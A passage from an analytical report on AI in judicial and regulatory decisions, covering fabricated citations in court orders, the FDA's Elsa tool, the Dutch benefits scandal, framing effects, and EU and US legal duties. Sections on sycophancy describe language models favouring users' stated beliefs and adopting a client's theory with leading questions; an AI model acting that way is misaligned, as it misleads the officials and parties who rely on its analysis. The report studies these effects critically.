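The first step, establishing the law's scope, mattered here because House Bill 1193 has exceptions. Without that step, a court can't tell whether the plaintiffs' examples are typical of the law or fall outside it. The Fifth Circuit read the law as not applying to scholarly work, student groups or creative work, and rejected the plaintiffs' fear that it would ban discussion of Martin Luther King, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The panel also faulted Wingate for accepting the plaintiffs' claims with "barely a glance" at the state's arguments, in passages reproduced in National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026).

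There is no public evidence that AI caused these failings, and judges misapplied Supreme Court tests long before chatbots existed. Wingate admitted AI use only in the July draft. The injunction followed a two-day hearing, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi's *Order* (2025) names three witnesses who testified and lists the parties from the plaintiffs' latest complaint. The panel wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda, but this was a jibe, and the panel did not find that AI had written the analysis.

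The legal errors alone could well have been enough to overturn the injunction. The invented material seems to have mattered more in the decision to reassign the case to a new judge. The Fifth Circuit calls reassignment extraordinary and rarely orders it. Under one of its two tests, the court considers whether the judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside his earlier views, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the benefit would outweigh the duplicated work. The panel reasoned that Judge Wingate had cut the false facts without reconsidering the result, and that embarrassment might tempt him to prove his first view right. Under the other test, the panel found that an objective observer might question his impartiality, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

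Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion, and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result, so two of the three judges endorsed the harsh language. The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate. Wingate told Grassley that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what it was.

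The plaintiffs suffered most of the consequences, although they had no part in the clerk's use of Perplexity and did not oppose the state's request to fix the errors. After more than a year of litigation, they have to make their case again before a new judge. Under the ruling, the state can enforce the law seven days after the deadline for seeking a rehearing passes or the court refuses one.

### New Jersey, Oklahoma and Georgia

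On the day Wingate's court withdrew its order, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against a drug company. The opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. The company's lawyers had sent a letter pointing out the errors. Neals later told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against a chambers policy that he had communicated only verbally. As in Mississippi, the draft was issued before the usual review.

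The ban did not keep AI text out of the opinion, and it may have made the error harder to catch. An intern who breaks a rule has a reason to keep quiet, and a judge who believes that nobody in chambers uses AI may not think to look for invented quotations.

Dechert reports that an Oklahoma judge who did his own research told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. No clerk or intern was involved, so the judge was responsible for checking output he had just chosen to rely on.

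In the Georgia case, a lawyer for one of the parties drafted an order with invented citations, and the trial judge signed it. The Georgia Court of Appeals decided the appeal, *Shahid v. Esaam*, on 30 June 2025. American trial judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which saves time. A court could therefore ban its own staff from using chatbots and still issue an order that a party's lawyer wrote with AI.

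A judge who receives such a draft might reasonably expect the lawyer to have read the cases, since lawyers can face penalties for false citations, and the other side to object to any errors. But the losing lawyer may focus on the result and never look up the citations, especially if the order repeats what the winning side argued all along. If neither lawyer has checked the citations, the judge's review before signing is the last check, and it may be less thorough than theirs would have been.

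### Invented studies at the drug regulator

The reports that Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, cited non-existent studies come from a July 2025 CNN investigation. CNN's sources were unnamed FDA employees, so outsiders can't check the individual examples. The claim is still credible, because Jeremy Walsh, the agency's AI chief, admitted to CNN that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models.

However, the reports do not show that an invented study affected a drug approval. The employees knew about the false studies because somebody had checked and caught them. One employee told CNN that Elsa's output was unreliable whenever there was no time to double-check it. The worrying cases would be those in which a reviewer had no time to check, and neither the employees nor the agency could easily count them.

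### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The failure in the Netherlands involved a risk model rather than invented text. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used the model to select childcare benefit applications that might contain mistakes or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand.

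The official could see that the model had given a family a high risk score, but not whether the reason was a missing invoice, a low income or a foreign passport. Because she couldn't check the reason, she could respond to the score only by looking for something wrong. She would often find something, because many families make small mistakes in their paperwork.

For years the authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not prove one payment might have to return a whole year's benefits, often thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until 2019. Families could therefore lose even on appeal, and appeals did little to expose the injustice. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

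The model was only part of the cause. Many parents came under suspicion through other investigations, including some that targeted whole childcare agencies, and officials and legislators had made the repayment rules. The model's contribution was to direct scrutiny unevenly. Suppose 5% of Dutch and 5% of foreign applicants have made a small mistake, and officials find every mistake in the files they open. If they open 10% of the Dutch files and 40% of the foreign ones, 0.5% of Dutch applicants and 2% of foreign applicants will face a demand for repayment. Each demand would rest on a real mistake, so a check of individual decisions would not reveal the problem. (These figures are invented.)

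### Why so many checks failed

Long chains of delegation can weaken checking as well as strengthen it. If three people each catch 70% of errors independently, only 2.7% get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if each assumes the others have read carefully and catches only 20%, 51% get through. Both chains look the same from outside. In Georgia, the chain included two lawyers and a judge, and each had some reason to think another had looked up the cases.

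A clerk's early draft usually has visible gaps, such as a blank where a citation should go or a note to confirm a name. An AI tool tends to fill those gaps with fluent text, so a first draft can look finished. This might be how an unreviewed draft passed for a final one in Mississippi, though Wingate has not said so.

Workload is a plausible but poorly documented cause. Wingate mentioned a "very busy docket" but blamed the skipped review. The FDA employee's remark about having no time is more direct evidence, and research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each default judgment. A shortage of time probably matters most where checking means reading a whole file, whereas looking up *Cousins* would have taken a minute.

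The more basic failure in Mississippi was that no particular person was responsible for checking. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft independently, and someone must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. An invented case would stand out because there would be nothing to print, but to catch an invented witness, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the court file.

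### Why the known cases are mostly invented citations

Anyone with a legal database can quickly check whether a case exists, but they have to read the case to discover that its outcome was misstated, as happened in New Jersey. Omissions are even harder to detect. When a reader does notice one, it isn't clear proof of an error, as a nonexistent case would be, because the judge may have seen the document and thought it unimportant.

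This difference distorts any list of known errors. Let *n* be the number of errors of each type and *d* the share that somebody detects. The share of known errors that are invented citations is

$$\frac{n_{\text{cite}}\, d_{\text{cite}}}{n_{\text{cite}}\, d_{\text{cite}} + n_{\text{omit}}\, d_{\text{omit}}}$$

Suppose AI-assisted decisions contain 100 invented citations and 300 serious omissions, and readers detect 60 of the citations and six of the omissions. Invented citations would then make up 91% of the known errors but only 25% of all errors. The true detection rates are unknown, but the rate for invented citations is surely much higher.

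The AI Hallucination Cases database, maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, mostly in documents that parties had filed. A case is included only if someone notices the fabrication and a court writes about it, so the total rises both when AI use spreads and when lawyers and judges get better at spotting fabrications. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents contained no fabrications. It helps show how fabrications happen, but it is nearly useless for comparing them with other kinds of error.

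Known cases also come disproportionately from disputes where a capable opponent could spot the error. Mississippi's lawyers knew who was suing their state, so 11 unfamiliar plaintiffs were an obvious mistake. An asylum seeker without a lawyer may never see the summary of his interview, and a drug company has no reason to complain about an error in its favour. If few errors are reported in those settings, that is only weak evidence that they are rare. An agency could look for them by reading a sample of files that nobody had complained about, as in the Los Angeles audit of default judgments.

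## How does the form of an output change the decision?

The way an AI output presents its content, or its framing, can change a decision even if every statement in it is true. Framing covers the output's wording, order, numbers and level of certainty, and whether it recommends a result. The best evidence that framing matters in court comes from real bail decisions in Kentucky. Most of the other experiments tested law students, members of the public or the AI models themselves, so they are weaker evidence about judges and officials.

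### Adding a recommendation to a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes the Wisconsin trial, in which judges received the score and the recommendation on the same printout. The trial therefore can't show what the recommendation added to the effect of the score.

Kentucky provides a cleaner comparison because bail judges there saw a risk score without a recommendation until June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants whose score was below a fixed cut-off. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to estimate the effect of the recommendation itself. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a judge who set lenient bail in 30 of 100 such cases without the recommendation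 would set it in about 40 with one.

The judges already had the score, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. Albright's results instead fit the explanation that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that she followed official advice. However, the data end in 2013, and most of Kentucky's early increase in releases later disappeared, so the effect may not last.

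A recommendation also contains a policy choice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that local officials decide which recommendation goes with each combination of scores. The same scores might therefore lead to a recommendation of release in one county and electronic monitoring in another. A judge who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much of it is prediction and how much is local policy.

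### The same 10% in three forms

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 defendants with a certain score miss a court date if released. A tool could describe one of these defendants in at least three ways:

| Wording | What the judge learns | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 10% is above a threshold that somebody chose | Danger, without its size |
| "One in ten people with this score miss court" | The probability | The 100 who miss court |
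| "Nine in ten people with this score attend" | The same probability | The 900 who attend |

A judge who detained all 1,000 defendants would prevent 100 missed court dates, but would also jail 900 people who would have come. She can work this out from either of the last two versions but not from "high risk". Whether a 10% risk is labeled "high" also depends on what it is compared with. It is twice the average in a court where 5% of defendants miss a date, but half the average in a court where 20% do.

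Labels also group unequal risks together. On Kentucky's 2011 scale, as the Minneapolis Fed reproduces it, scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant with 14 points therefore got the same label as one with 24, but a different label from one with 13. Judges may already struggle to distinguish between high-risk defendants. In the bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A single "high risk" label would not help judges tell these groups apart.

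Two ways of stating the same risk in numbers can lead to different decisions. In an experiment from 2000, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from hospital. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused, compared with 21% when told that the patient had a 20% chance of committing one. A count may make it easier to picture the violent patients. The result is old and comes from clinicians, and it doesn't show how judges respond to a label instead of a number.

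"One in ten" is also a stronger claim than "high risk", because anyone with enough records can check it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of risk scores report whether predicted probabilities match what happened. A court that prints "one in ten" without checking it against outcomes gives judges a precise figure that may be wrong.

### Chance of success or chance of failure

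The wording of a probability also affects language models. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal or consumer rights. One version of each prompt stated the chance of success, such as 60%, and another stated the matching 40% chance of failure. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain to the proposed action.

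The model's answer changed in 32.4% of comparisons, though reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. In 60% of the changes, the model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure. This could still matter to an official, who has to decide for herself if the answer is "uncertain" but can simply follow a "no".

Random variation explains only a small part of the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed about 7% of the time, while answers to the two wordings disagreed 34% of the time. All seven models in the main test showed the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 23% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 33% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 63%.

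Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the changes from 34% to 7%. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced them only to 23%. More consistent advice isn't necessarily better, and most of the scenarios had no agreed right answer.

The test did not include anyone who acted on the advice. However, three people rated a sample of answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and they found the answers to failure prompts more directive (3.55 against 3.23 out of 5). The wording of a prompt can therefore affect how firm the advice seems to someone who never saw the prompt.

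In a related effect, judges' recommendations can depend on whether a settlement is framed as a gain or a loss. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges more than 20 years ago. In one paper exercise, which didn't involve AI, the judges considered a settlement slightly better than the expected result of a trial. About 40% recommended it when they saw the case from the side of the plaintiff, who would gain money, compared with 25% from the side of the defendant, who would lose money.

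### Numbers that pull a figure towards them

The same magistrate judges also estimated damages for a man severely injured by a truck. Half of them first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case because it was supposedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. His injuries were so serious that the request had no merit, and the $75,000 threshold was no help in estimating the right award. But the judges who ruled on the request awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

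Psychologists call this anchoring. It has more support than most effects in this section, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite several experiments with judges and jurors, as well as evidence from court records. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, adds that knowing about such biases in the abstract does not seem enough to overcome them.

An AI memo can introduce irrelevant numbers without recommending any of them. For example, a summary for a regulator deciding on a fine might mention the statutory maximum, the company's first offer and a famous penalty in another industry. Even if all three are accurate, one or more could raise or lower the fine she sets.

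It is harder to tell whether a figure that the AI recommends has anchored the regulator. If the figure reflects similar past cases, she should probably move towards it, so a high weight of advice does not prove anchoring. An agency could separate anchoring from reasonable reliance by giving two groups of officials memos that are identical except for an irrelevant amount. Any consistent difference between the groups' fines would be due to anchoring.

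### How certain the output sounds

Expressions of doubt can make people rely less on wrong answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 members of the public answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

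An expression of doubt is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a tool produces 100 summaries, ten of them wrong. A warning on every page that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell the official where to look. But if the tool marks 20 summaries as doubtful, and eight of the ten wrong ones are among them, she can find most of the errors by checking a fifth of the files. (These figures are invented.)

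Current models' ratings of their own confidence may not be reliable enough to show beside their advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Wording the same probability in terms of failure instead of success moved the rating by an average of 0.7 points. If a tool displayed that rating, two officials with the same evidence could see different ratings because they had phrased their questions differently.

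Hedged advice may also have a drawback. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), some research suggests that people challenge a model less forcefully when it expresses uncertainty. A modest tone might make an answer seem more honest and so less in need of checking.

### Explanations

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were members of the public, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from the law school admission test. Their results were no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone.

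A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models. Its 308 participants relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the answers came with explanations, probably because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Research that Worledge and colleagues cite also supports Posner's doubt that a model's stated reasons led to its answer.

By contrast, another kind of explanation did not change judges' decisions in a study by Yacoby and colleagues. They showed eight sitting state judges what would have changed a risk tool's recommendation. For example, it would have been less restrictive if the defendant had one fewer conviction. The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench and already used the tool in their work. Each spent about an hour thinking aloud about invented defendants, and together they made about 35 decisions.

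At first, the judges thought the explanation described a real change in the defendant's record. Once they understood that it was hypothetical, they ignored it, because their job was to judge the actual person. Coaching them to use it did not help. They therefore missed its practical value, which is that it can show when a single conviction determines the recommendation, so a judge can look up how old or serious that conviction was.

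These judges also saw the explanation only after they had decided, when they may have been reluctant to change their minds, so the study is a poor test of explanations given with the advice. It does show that an explanation can be accurate and still not fit how judges reason.

### Links to the source

An explanation is most useful when it lets the reader check the answer, as Fok and Weld argued in 2024. In a 2025 experiment that supports this, Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. But the participants were members of the public, and an official with a large caseload may not open the sources.

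The experiment with the Default Assistant, which links its recommendations to the case file, can't show how much the links helped, because the comparison group had no AI advice. A third group with recommendations but no links would have shown the links' effect.

Chen and colleagues gave lay readers a tool that linked its interpretations of a judgment to the relevant passages, but the tool did not reliably improve comprehension.

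Worledge and colleagues cite research in which models made fewer unsupported claims when they selected the evidence before writing than when they wrote the text and citations together. A model that writes both together may generate a claim first and then attach a passage that only roughly supports it.

Checking also takes time. If a memo has 30 links and each takes ten seconds to open and read, checking them all takes five minutes. Research attorneys in Los Angeles spend only four minutes on an entire default judgment.

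### Highlights or a summary

Highlighting the important passages of a document seems to save more time than summarising it. Nielsen and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of 206 law students working on legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. According to Worledge and colleagues, AI highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured drop in quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

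A plausible reason is that students with a summary still had to find each point in the complaint before they could use it, while highlights already marked the place. Highlighting also leaves the rest of the document in view, so a reader may notice an exception in the sentence after a highlighted one that a summary might have left out.

It is less clear whether highlighting is safe. The experiment measured no drop, but it could have missed a small one, and an omission that rarely matters would be especially hard to detect. Readers may skip text that isn't highlighted, so if the AI misses the key passage, highlights could be worse than none. The experiment also dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models might write more useful summaries. The Home Office trial found that summaries saved asylum officials time, but specialists had already removed the bad ones.

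### One side or both

A model given only one party's account tends to write an analysis that favours that party. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 461 Chinese and American court cases. For each case, legal experts separated what a party had claimed from what the court had found. An AI system then played a client who believed the party's version, and the model being tested played the lawyer. The lawyer could ask up to ten rounds of questions before writing a legal memo, which other models scored against the court's findings.

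The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.93 out of 1 for making claims that its interview with the client supported, but only 0.56 for legal reasoning. Its memos often failed to correct or resolve the points that mattered. A reader who compared such a memo with the interview would find few invented claims and might wrongly conclude that the analysis was sound.

In an example from the paper, a client insists that an agreement is invalid. The model accepts this theory, puts leading questions to the client, and repeats the conclusion in its memo. The same problem could arise if a regulator's tool reads only a company's application, or if a court's tool reads an unopposed claim.

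The experiment shows how models write, but not whether one-sided memos mislead judges. Judges usually know that a party's brief is partisan and can allow for that. They may be less cautious with an AI memo that looks neutral, but this needs testing with judges.

Presenting both sides can also mislead. If strong evidence points one way and a single weak study points the other, giving each a paragraph makes the question look more evenly balanced than it is. A two-sided memo therefore has to show how strong the evidence is for each side.

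### Before or after the reader decides

Asking people to form their own view before they see advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach and two others in 2021 with 199 online participants, who chose which ingredients to replace to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, the three designs led participants to accept wrong advice less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. But participants most disliked the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

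Dominguez Braswell proposes something similar for judges. An AI system would record a judge's tentative view after a first reading and show it to the judge at the end. She acknowledges a poorly designed version could harden a first instinct instead of testing it. The record would also reveal the judge's private thinking, so she argues it needs the same protection as a judge's notes.

Whether it helps depends on how accurate the advice is. As in the formula for accuracy, let *p* be the share of advice that is correct. Suppose that deciding first makes a judge follow wrong advice less often, by Δ*w*, but also makes her follow correct advice less often, by Δ*c*. Her accuracy improves only if

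$$(1 - p) \times \Delta w > p \times \Delta c$$

The judge in the earlier example follows 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. Suppose deciding first reduces these rates to 90% and 40%. If the advice is right 60% of the time, her accuracy rises from 73% to 78%. If the advice is right 90% of the time, her accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87%, because more of the additional advice she rejects is good than bad. These figures are invented, but they show why a court should measure both rates before it requires judges to decide first. A court might still accept slightly lower accuracy if the law requires the judge to exercise her own judgment.

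### How a question can frame the answer

Users also frame the output, often without noticing. In the care home case, suppose the officer types, "Why did the home break its licence in March?" The question assumes that it did, so the search may again miss the letter that suspended the staffing condition. The officer has also asked for reasons, so the model's most natural response is to list some. Training may make this worse, because companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

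A better question would be, "Did the home break its licence, and what suggests that it did not?" This prompts the model to look for exceptions, though it may still miss the letter.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found much more of it when users made a statement than when they asked a question. It also increased when users sounded more certain and when they wrote in the first person. "I'm sure the home broke its licence" would therefore be a particularly bad prompt.

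Turning a user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A court's software could do this automatically, but it would also have to remove the statement's assumption, because a question like "Why did the home break its licence?" still assumes that the home broke it.

Loaded wording has a similar effect. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on 23 combinations of topic and country, changing either a question's terminology or its premise. Both changes moved every model's average answer towards the side the question favoured. The direction of the effect was the same whichever of three other models scored the answers. The topics were ideological rather than legal, but legal disputes often involve similar choices of wording, such as "tax avoidance" or "tax planning".

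Judge Schlegel warns in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that a polished AI argument for a first guess is more dangerous for judges than for lawyers, whose job is to argue one side. A judge may get such an argument if she consults AI before reading the record. The risk is greater if a clerk writes the prompt and the judge receives only the memo, because she can't see the assumptions in the prompt.

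### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

| Feature | Likely effect | Who or what the experiments tested | Strength for courts and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation added to a score | More decisions that follow it | Kentucky bail judges in real cases | Strong for bail, at least at first |
| Label such as "high risk" | Hides the size of the risk, with an unknown effect on decisions | Clinicians, who compared two numerical forms | Weak |
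| Chance of failure instead of success | More cautious advice from models | Seven models, and judges in a related exercise without AI | Strong for models, weak for officials |
| Irrelevant number | Pulls awards towards it | Federal magistrate judges, without AI | Strong for judges, weak for AI memos |
| Stated uncertainty | Less acceptance of wrong answers | Members of the public | Weak |
| Written explanation | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Members of the public | Moderate |
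| Explanation of what would change the result | No visible effect | Eight state judges | Weak |
| Links to sources | Less acceptance of wrong answers | Members of the public | Moderate |
| Highlights instead of a summary | Faster work | 206 law students | Moderate for speed, weak for quality |
| One-sided material | Analysis that favours that side | 26 models | Moderate for models, weak for officials |
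| Deciding before seeing advice | Less acceptance of wrong advice | Members of the public | Weak |
| Leading question or confident statement | More agreement with the user | Language models | Strong for models, weak for officials |

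## What must a decision-maker who used AI advice do and disclose?

Laws and official guidance in several countries require a decision-maker who uses AI advice to still decide for herself, check the tool's output and give reasons that a court can review. They differ on whether she must tell the parties that she used AI, and judges often have no clear duty to do so.

### Deciding personally

Someone who holds a legal power must generally exercise it herself, unless the law lets her pass it on. Lawyers call this the rule against delegation, and it is much older than AI. The rule allows help from clerks and researchers, so the difficulty is telling help from delegation.

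The Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period when Osman had beds available but no residents. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim because Osman's side had given notice of the dispute almost three years after the health body's refusal, and the contract allowed 90 days.

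Quebec courts can't correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, so even a badly reasoned award normally stands. Osman still won, because Judge Martin Sheehan held that the parties, who had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten, had a right to a decision by the person they chose. The arbitrator had supported his reasoning with one article and four earlier rulings that didn't exist. The health body objected that no expert had shown that he used AI. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up checking the result.

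One of Sheehan's arguments is that writing reasons helps a judge test her decision. He quoted an appeal court's remark that a judge often discovers that her first impression was wrong only when she tries to justify it. If a tool writes the justification, she loses that test, even if she chose the outcome herself. This is a good argument against deciding first and letting AI draft the ruling. But it also applies to law clerks' drafts, and Sheehan accepted help from clerks as long as the decision-maker stays responsible for the drafting.

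The invented citations prove that the arbitrator did not check his sources, but they are weaker evidence that he delegated the decision to AI. He may have decided that the notice was late and then asked a chatbot for support. Even if he did, Sheehan is right that the fake rulings were central to the reasoning, so looking them up might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

The ruling does not make every AI-assisted award invalid. Sheehan wrote that a court must weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the result, and that minor use of AI might be harmless. On an ordinary appeal, a court might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award, so other courts have yet to test the approach. The approach also depends on the delegation being careless,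 because probably nobody would notice the same breach if an arbitrator handed the whole decision to a tool that cited real cases.

Parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role. The American Arbitration Association's technology chief says its AI arbitrator is meant to "let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output (Suttle, 2026, *Judge Dread?*). The Quebec ruling might not prohibit this, because it was based on what the parties had agreed. But judges and regulators get their power from the law, so the parties' consent would not normally allow them to hand it over.

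### Overseeing the system

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
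- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. A provider could meet the second by explaining automation bias in the manual and on the screen, and the Act would not require anyone to show that judges then accepted fewer wrong answers. The provider also can't give a judge more time per case. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility as divided asymmetrically between providers and the bodies that use their systems.

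The high-risk category includes AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. *Recital 61*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, justifies this by the risk of bias, errors and opacity. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what the category covers:

| AI tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
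| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk |
| Drafts payment orders or small-claims decisions | High-risk |
| Picks precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches and summarises published case law | Exempt, as a narrow task |
| Points out factual questions that a judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt, as a check on completed work |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence, or searches it | Outside the category |
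| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category |

The Commission's treatment of timelines and evidence searches is hard to defend. It reasons that these tools organise material without evaluating it, but a timeline has to leave out most of the file, and in the care home example the decisive error was a search that missed one letter. The Commission assesses a combined system as a whole, so a search built into a drafting tool would count as high-risk. A court that bought the two separately could be required to oversee the draft but not the search behind it.

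Many regulators fall outside these rules. The entry on justice covers courts and some private dispute resolution, and other entries cover officials who decide matters such as benefits and asylum claims. No entry appears to cover a tool that summarises a company's application to sell a drug or run a reactor.

No court has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Some systems that public authorities already use may have until 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

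The law can also ban a use of AI outright. Unlike oversight, a ban does not depend on a busy judge noticing a bad prediction. Brazil's courts may not use AI to predict reoffending from personality traits, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). The AI Act similarly bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

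### When a score counts as the decision

An official can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by signing the result herself. The EU's Court of Justice made this clear in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

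EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision, rejecting SCHUFA's defence, which was in effect that a score is not a decision. The Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and refused the loan in almost all cases where it was too low.

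If the score had not counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it to OQ, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally does not know how the score works. A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless the person consented, a contract made it necessary or a law with suitable safeguards authorised it. The person can also ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

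The Court set no threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges who saw a recommendation of cash bail followed it only about 52% of the time (18.2 of every 35.3 cases), far short of "almost all". This comparison is only illustrative, since a separate EU law covers data in criminal cases. But a benefits office whose staff nearly always cut payments after a bad score would be much more like the German banks. The same reasoning might extend to a draft decision that officials almost always sign, though the Court did not rule on that.

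An agency might try to escape the test by telling staff to override the AI's advice more often, but random overrides would make its decisions worse without giving anyone an explanation. The judgment also doesn't help a company whose licence application fails, because data protection law protects individuals, not companies.

### Giving reasons and allowing a challenge

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk score that the defendant could see but not fully test. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, and the judge mentioned that it rated him high risk when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy while the developer kept secret how it weighted the factors behind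 it.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the facts behind them, many of which came from his own answers. But it also limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings that:

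- the developer treats the method as a trade secret
- the scores describe groups, not the individual
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are useful background, but they are the same in every report, so a judge can't use them to determine whether this defendant's score is wrong. Judges can also easily meet the demand for independent reasons after the fact. The judge in Loomis's case later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which may be true, but neither Loomis nor an appeal court could check it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers.

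The EU's Court of Justice allowed less secrecy in a 2025 case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a person has a right to learn how the system actually used her data to reach the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under this procedure, a Wisconsin judge could have examined the weights without publishing them.

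It is less settled whether an AI output belongs in the record, the set of documents that a reviewing court examines. A sensible rule would be to include an output only if it adds information about the case. A risk score is a new claim about the defendant, so he should be able to answer it. The same applies to a memo that contains facts from the web, like the draft in the Mississippi case. A memo that only reorganises what the parties filed is closer to a clerk's notes, which courts normally keep private.

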